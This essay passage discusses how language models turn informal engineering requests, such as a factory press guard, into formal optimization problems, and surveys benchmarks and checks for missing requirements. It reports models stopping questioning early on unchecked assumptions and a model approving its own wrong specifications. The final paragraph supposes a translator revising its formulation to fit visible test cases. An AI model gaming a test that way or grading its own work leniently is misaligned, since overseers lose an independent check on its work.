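Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models would probably score higher. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Of the 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it still wrote a correct program for 153. It could solve those 153 problems without being able to state exactly what they required, roughly like Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride but can't explain how.

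Optimization problems with complicated rules are harder. Lyu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation*, collected 50 of them from research papers and industrial cases. A single rule, such as one that every aircraft must have maintenance after 100 flight hours, may need several constraints. Their system, which looks up templates for common rules, solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% for Grok 4 and 39.8% for GPT-5. All three produced programs that ran more than 80% of the time, so in roughly 40% of attempts the program ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Peran and colleagues' survey cites a more extreme result from work on ReLoop, a method for checking formulations, in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations ran but only 0.5% were correct.

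The types of error seem to change as models improve. In *FrontierOR* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 most often made errors in specifying constraints (39.1% of its errors), while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 most often made ordinary programming mistakes.

Scores that depend on the final answer can also be too generous. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, inserted errors into correct formulations. Of the 5,545 damaged versions, 1,321 still gave the right optimal value, so a benchmark that compared only the values would have passed them. The reference answers can be wrong too. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that half of one section of a planning benchmark, 3,086 tasks, did not match its own reference formalizations. Some newer benchmarks guard against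 this. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) describes one that restates 223 industrial problems in words and checks them through independent reconstruction and expert review.

### A benchmark for what the user left out

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Ask Before You Optimize* that most of these benchmarks assume a complete description, and they built one with incomplete descriptions. They took 100 complete optimization problems, hid 178 facts about goals, constraints and assumptions, and gave language models the rest. A hidden fact might be whether a delivery vehicle has to return to its depot. The models could question a simulated user that had the hidden facts but never volunteered them.

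The best off-the-shelf model, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered all the important facts in 58.3% of runs. The models typically asked two to four questions and then declared themselves ready, often after assuming an answer to something they had never asked about. Ge and colleagues' method keeps a list of unresolved points and ties each question to one of them. With multiple-choice questions, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the model asked ten questions per run instead of two or three. With open questions, the gain was smaller, and the model still stopped too early in 41% of runs.

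This benchmark tests whether a translator asks for something that the user can supply. Every hidden fact came from a problem that somebody had already written out in full. *SAILOR* (2026), which describes a system for recovering missing numbers, explicitly states a similar assumption that users may not know which values the problem needs but can provide them when asked. In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge is relational. None of these benchmarks covers a requirement that the user would recognize only after seeing a bad design.

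Even for relational knowledge, the translator depends on the user. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that models can hardly make up for a vague request when they lack what the user knows. Checklists of what a request should include improved performance by 15–82% on average. A company could keep such a checklist for press guards in its library, with a line for what happened to the previous guard.

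### Translating the problem back into words

If the translator writes "delay ≥ 1", a second language model can turn this back into "The guard must add at least one second to each cycle." The foreman can then see, without reading formulas, that this is the opposite of what he asked for.

Liu and colleagues automate the comparison. One model describes the structure of the finished formal problem in words, and another compares that description with the structure of the original request. They check the solution in the same way, so a model can flag a solution in which, for example, more water leaves a reservoir than enters it. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a simple prompt. Part of that gain comes from identifying the type of problem first.

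*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another translation, in which a model formalizes the back-translated text. A program then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Round trips are not clearly better than asking a model to compare the two texts directly. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which the round trip scored 0.65 and direct judging scored 0.85, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

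Using a language model as the judge has its own risks. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own work, it approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications. When Vaccarino and colleagues let a language model criticize and repair formal problems, it broke 11.8% of the correct ones. Repairs based on fixed, programmed checks broke 1.3%.

The engineer asked for a press guard that prevents as many hand injuries as possible, and the back-translation is "Choose the guard with the fewest injuries per million cycles." The two match, so nobody notices that the removal rate is missing. A more useful report would add that the problem sets no limit on the time the guard takes, but a model can add this only if it already has some basis for treating time as relevant.

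### Trying guards with a known history

Agarwal and colleagues' method also works for physical designs. Suppose the factory once had a slow guard like A, which operators left behind the press, and a quick one like B, which they kept on. An engineer can enter both into the formal problem before the solver starts. A scores 1 injury per million cycles and B scores 5, so the guard that failed ranks higher. Two old guards are enough to show that a requirement is missing but not what it is, so somebody still has to remember why operators left the slow guard behind the press.

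Failed designs are important for testing specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications only on cases they should accept, 76.6% passed. When the tests also included cases they should reject, 57.8% passed. A company that keeps drawings only of its successful guards could run just the first, easier test.

The collection also has to include failures caused by the missing requirement. If one failed guard in ten failed because it blocked the operator's view, a random sample of 20 failures has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one such guard. If the share is one in a thousand, because designers have always known not to build such guards, the chance is 2%. Old guards would therefore expose the problem with guard A but probably not the one with guard C.

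### Asking for the most extreme design

An engineer can also ask the solver for the strangest design that the formal problem would accept. If *f*(*x*) is the score to minimize, *f** is the best score found and *h*(*x*) is some feature of the design, the solver can

maximize *h*(*x*) subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ *f** + ε,

where ε is how much worse a score the engineer would tolerate. Minimizing *h*(*x*) gives the opposite extreme.

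For the press, let *h* be the delay. Nothing in the formal problem limits it, so the solver might return a guard that protects as well as guard A but takes a minute to open and close. Over a million cycles, that would add almost 17,000 hours of waiting. Anyone who has run a press would say that the operators would remove the guard within hours. Someone with that experience can see the problem without having thought of the requirement beforehand or knowing the 30% figure. SAGA's analyzer also looks for faults in high-scoring designs, but only after an optimization run, and it has to recognize them itself.

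Li and Hai's experiments show why a person is hard to replace here. Their program changes the numbers in a formal problem, sometimes to extreme values, and checks that the best solution responds as it should. A larger budget, for example, should never make the best plan worse. The program raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations. With a complete reference formulation to compare against, it caught all 270 missing constraints that met the conditions for its test. Without the reference, it caught none of the 846 missing constraints in the experiment. The remaining problem doesn't show that a constraint was deleted, so a check needs outside knowledge, which in the press example is the engineer's sense of what is absurd.

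The method only covers features that somebody thinks to vary. Delay is an obvious one, but visibility may not be. Showing the engineer a drawing of each extreme design as well as its numbers helps catch features nobody thought to vary. A guard with the smallest possible openings would look like a steel box, and the engineer might then ask how anyone could see the die.

### A formal problem that the engineer can read

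Experts could find some missing requirements by reading the formal problem directly if its notation were clear enough. Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues (2026), in *DSL or Code?*, compared two notations at Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company whose analysts know the business but are not always experts in formal modeling. A language model can write the optimization problem for them in Python or in AMPL, a modeling language that looks much like ordinary algebra. Language models have seen far more Python than AMPL, so the team wanted to know whether the AMPL version, though more readable, would contain more mistakes.

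The study used GPT and Gemini models to generate more than 11,000 specifications from public problems and Kinaxis cases. Python had no statistically significant advantage over AMPL in correctness. AMPL specifications also ran at least as often as Python ones, provided that the language model first organized the problem description into goals, quantities and constraints and then used the solver's error messages to make repairs.

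One of their examples is a factory that wants high revenue and low storage costs. The AMPL version uses "maximize" for revenue and "minimize" for storage. The solver behind the Python version accepts only one direction, so the program maximizes both and gives storage a weight of −1. A reader who overlooks the minus sign will think the factory wants high storage costs. AMPL also keeps the data in a separate file, which makes the logic shorter to read.

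The objective for the press guard might look like this in AMPL:

```
minimize Injuries:
    sum {g in GUARDS} injuries_in_place[g] * chosen[g];
```

A safety engineer who reads "injuries_in_place" may well ask about injuries when the guard is not in place. If the translator had named the quantity "injuries", she would have less reason to ask. Ayoughi and colleagues measured whether specifications ran and gave the right solution. Their results suggest that a company can give experts the readable version without losing accuracy, but they didn't measure how often experts notice omissions in AMPL.

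### Who has to hold the expertise

| Check | Would it expose the missing removal rate? | Expertise needed | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back into words | No, because the request omits it too | Understanding both texts | The translator, or preferably a separate model |
| Trying known guards | Yes, if the collection includes a slow guard that operators removed | Records of failures and their causes | The library, with help from people who remember the guards |
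| Asking for extreme designs | Very likely, once someone sees the slowest guard | Experience of how operators react | A reviewer who knows the workshop |
| Reading the formal problem | Perhaps, if the wording prompts the question | The same experience and some practice with the notation | A reviewer, ideally with a modeler to help |

A translator can find most mistranslations without an expert's help. It is much worse at finding its own omissions, because it would check the formal problem with the same knowledge it used to write the problem. If it had thought of removal rates, it would probably have asked about them already. The checks that reveal omissions depend on a record of something that went wrong or on a person who can picture the press guard in use. That person might be an operator, who needs no engineering training to object to a one-minute delay.

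These checks also make better use of reviewers' time. An hour spent on the formal problem for press guards can improve every design the solver later produces from it, rather than just one finished guard. Reviewers also miss many faults in finished work. Whatever they find can go into the library, for example as a limit on delay.

The company should hide some of its old guards from the translator. Agarwal and colleagues showed their agents only three good cases per problem and hid the rest until the agents had submitted their specifications. If the translator could see the whole collection, it might revise the formal problem until the problem ranked every guard correctly, perhaps with a rule that fits only those guards. The collection would then no longer be an independent test, and the next missing requirement could go unnoticed.
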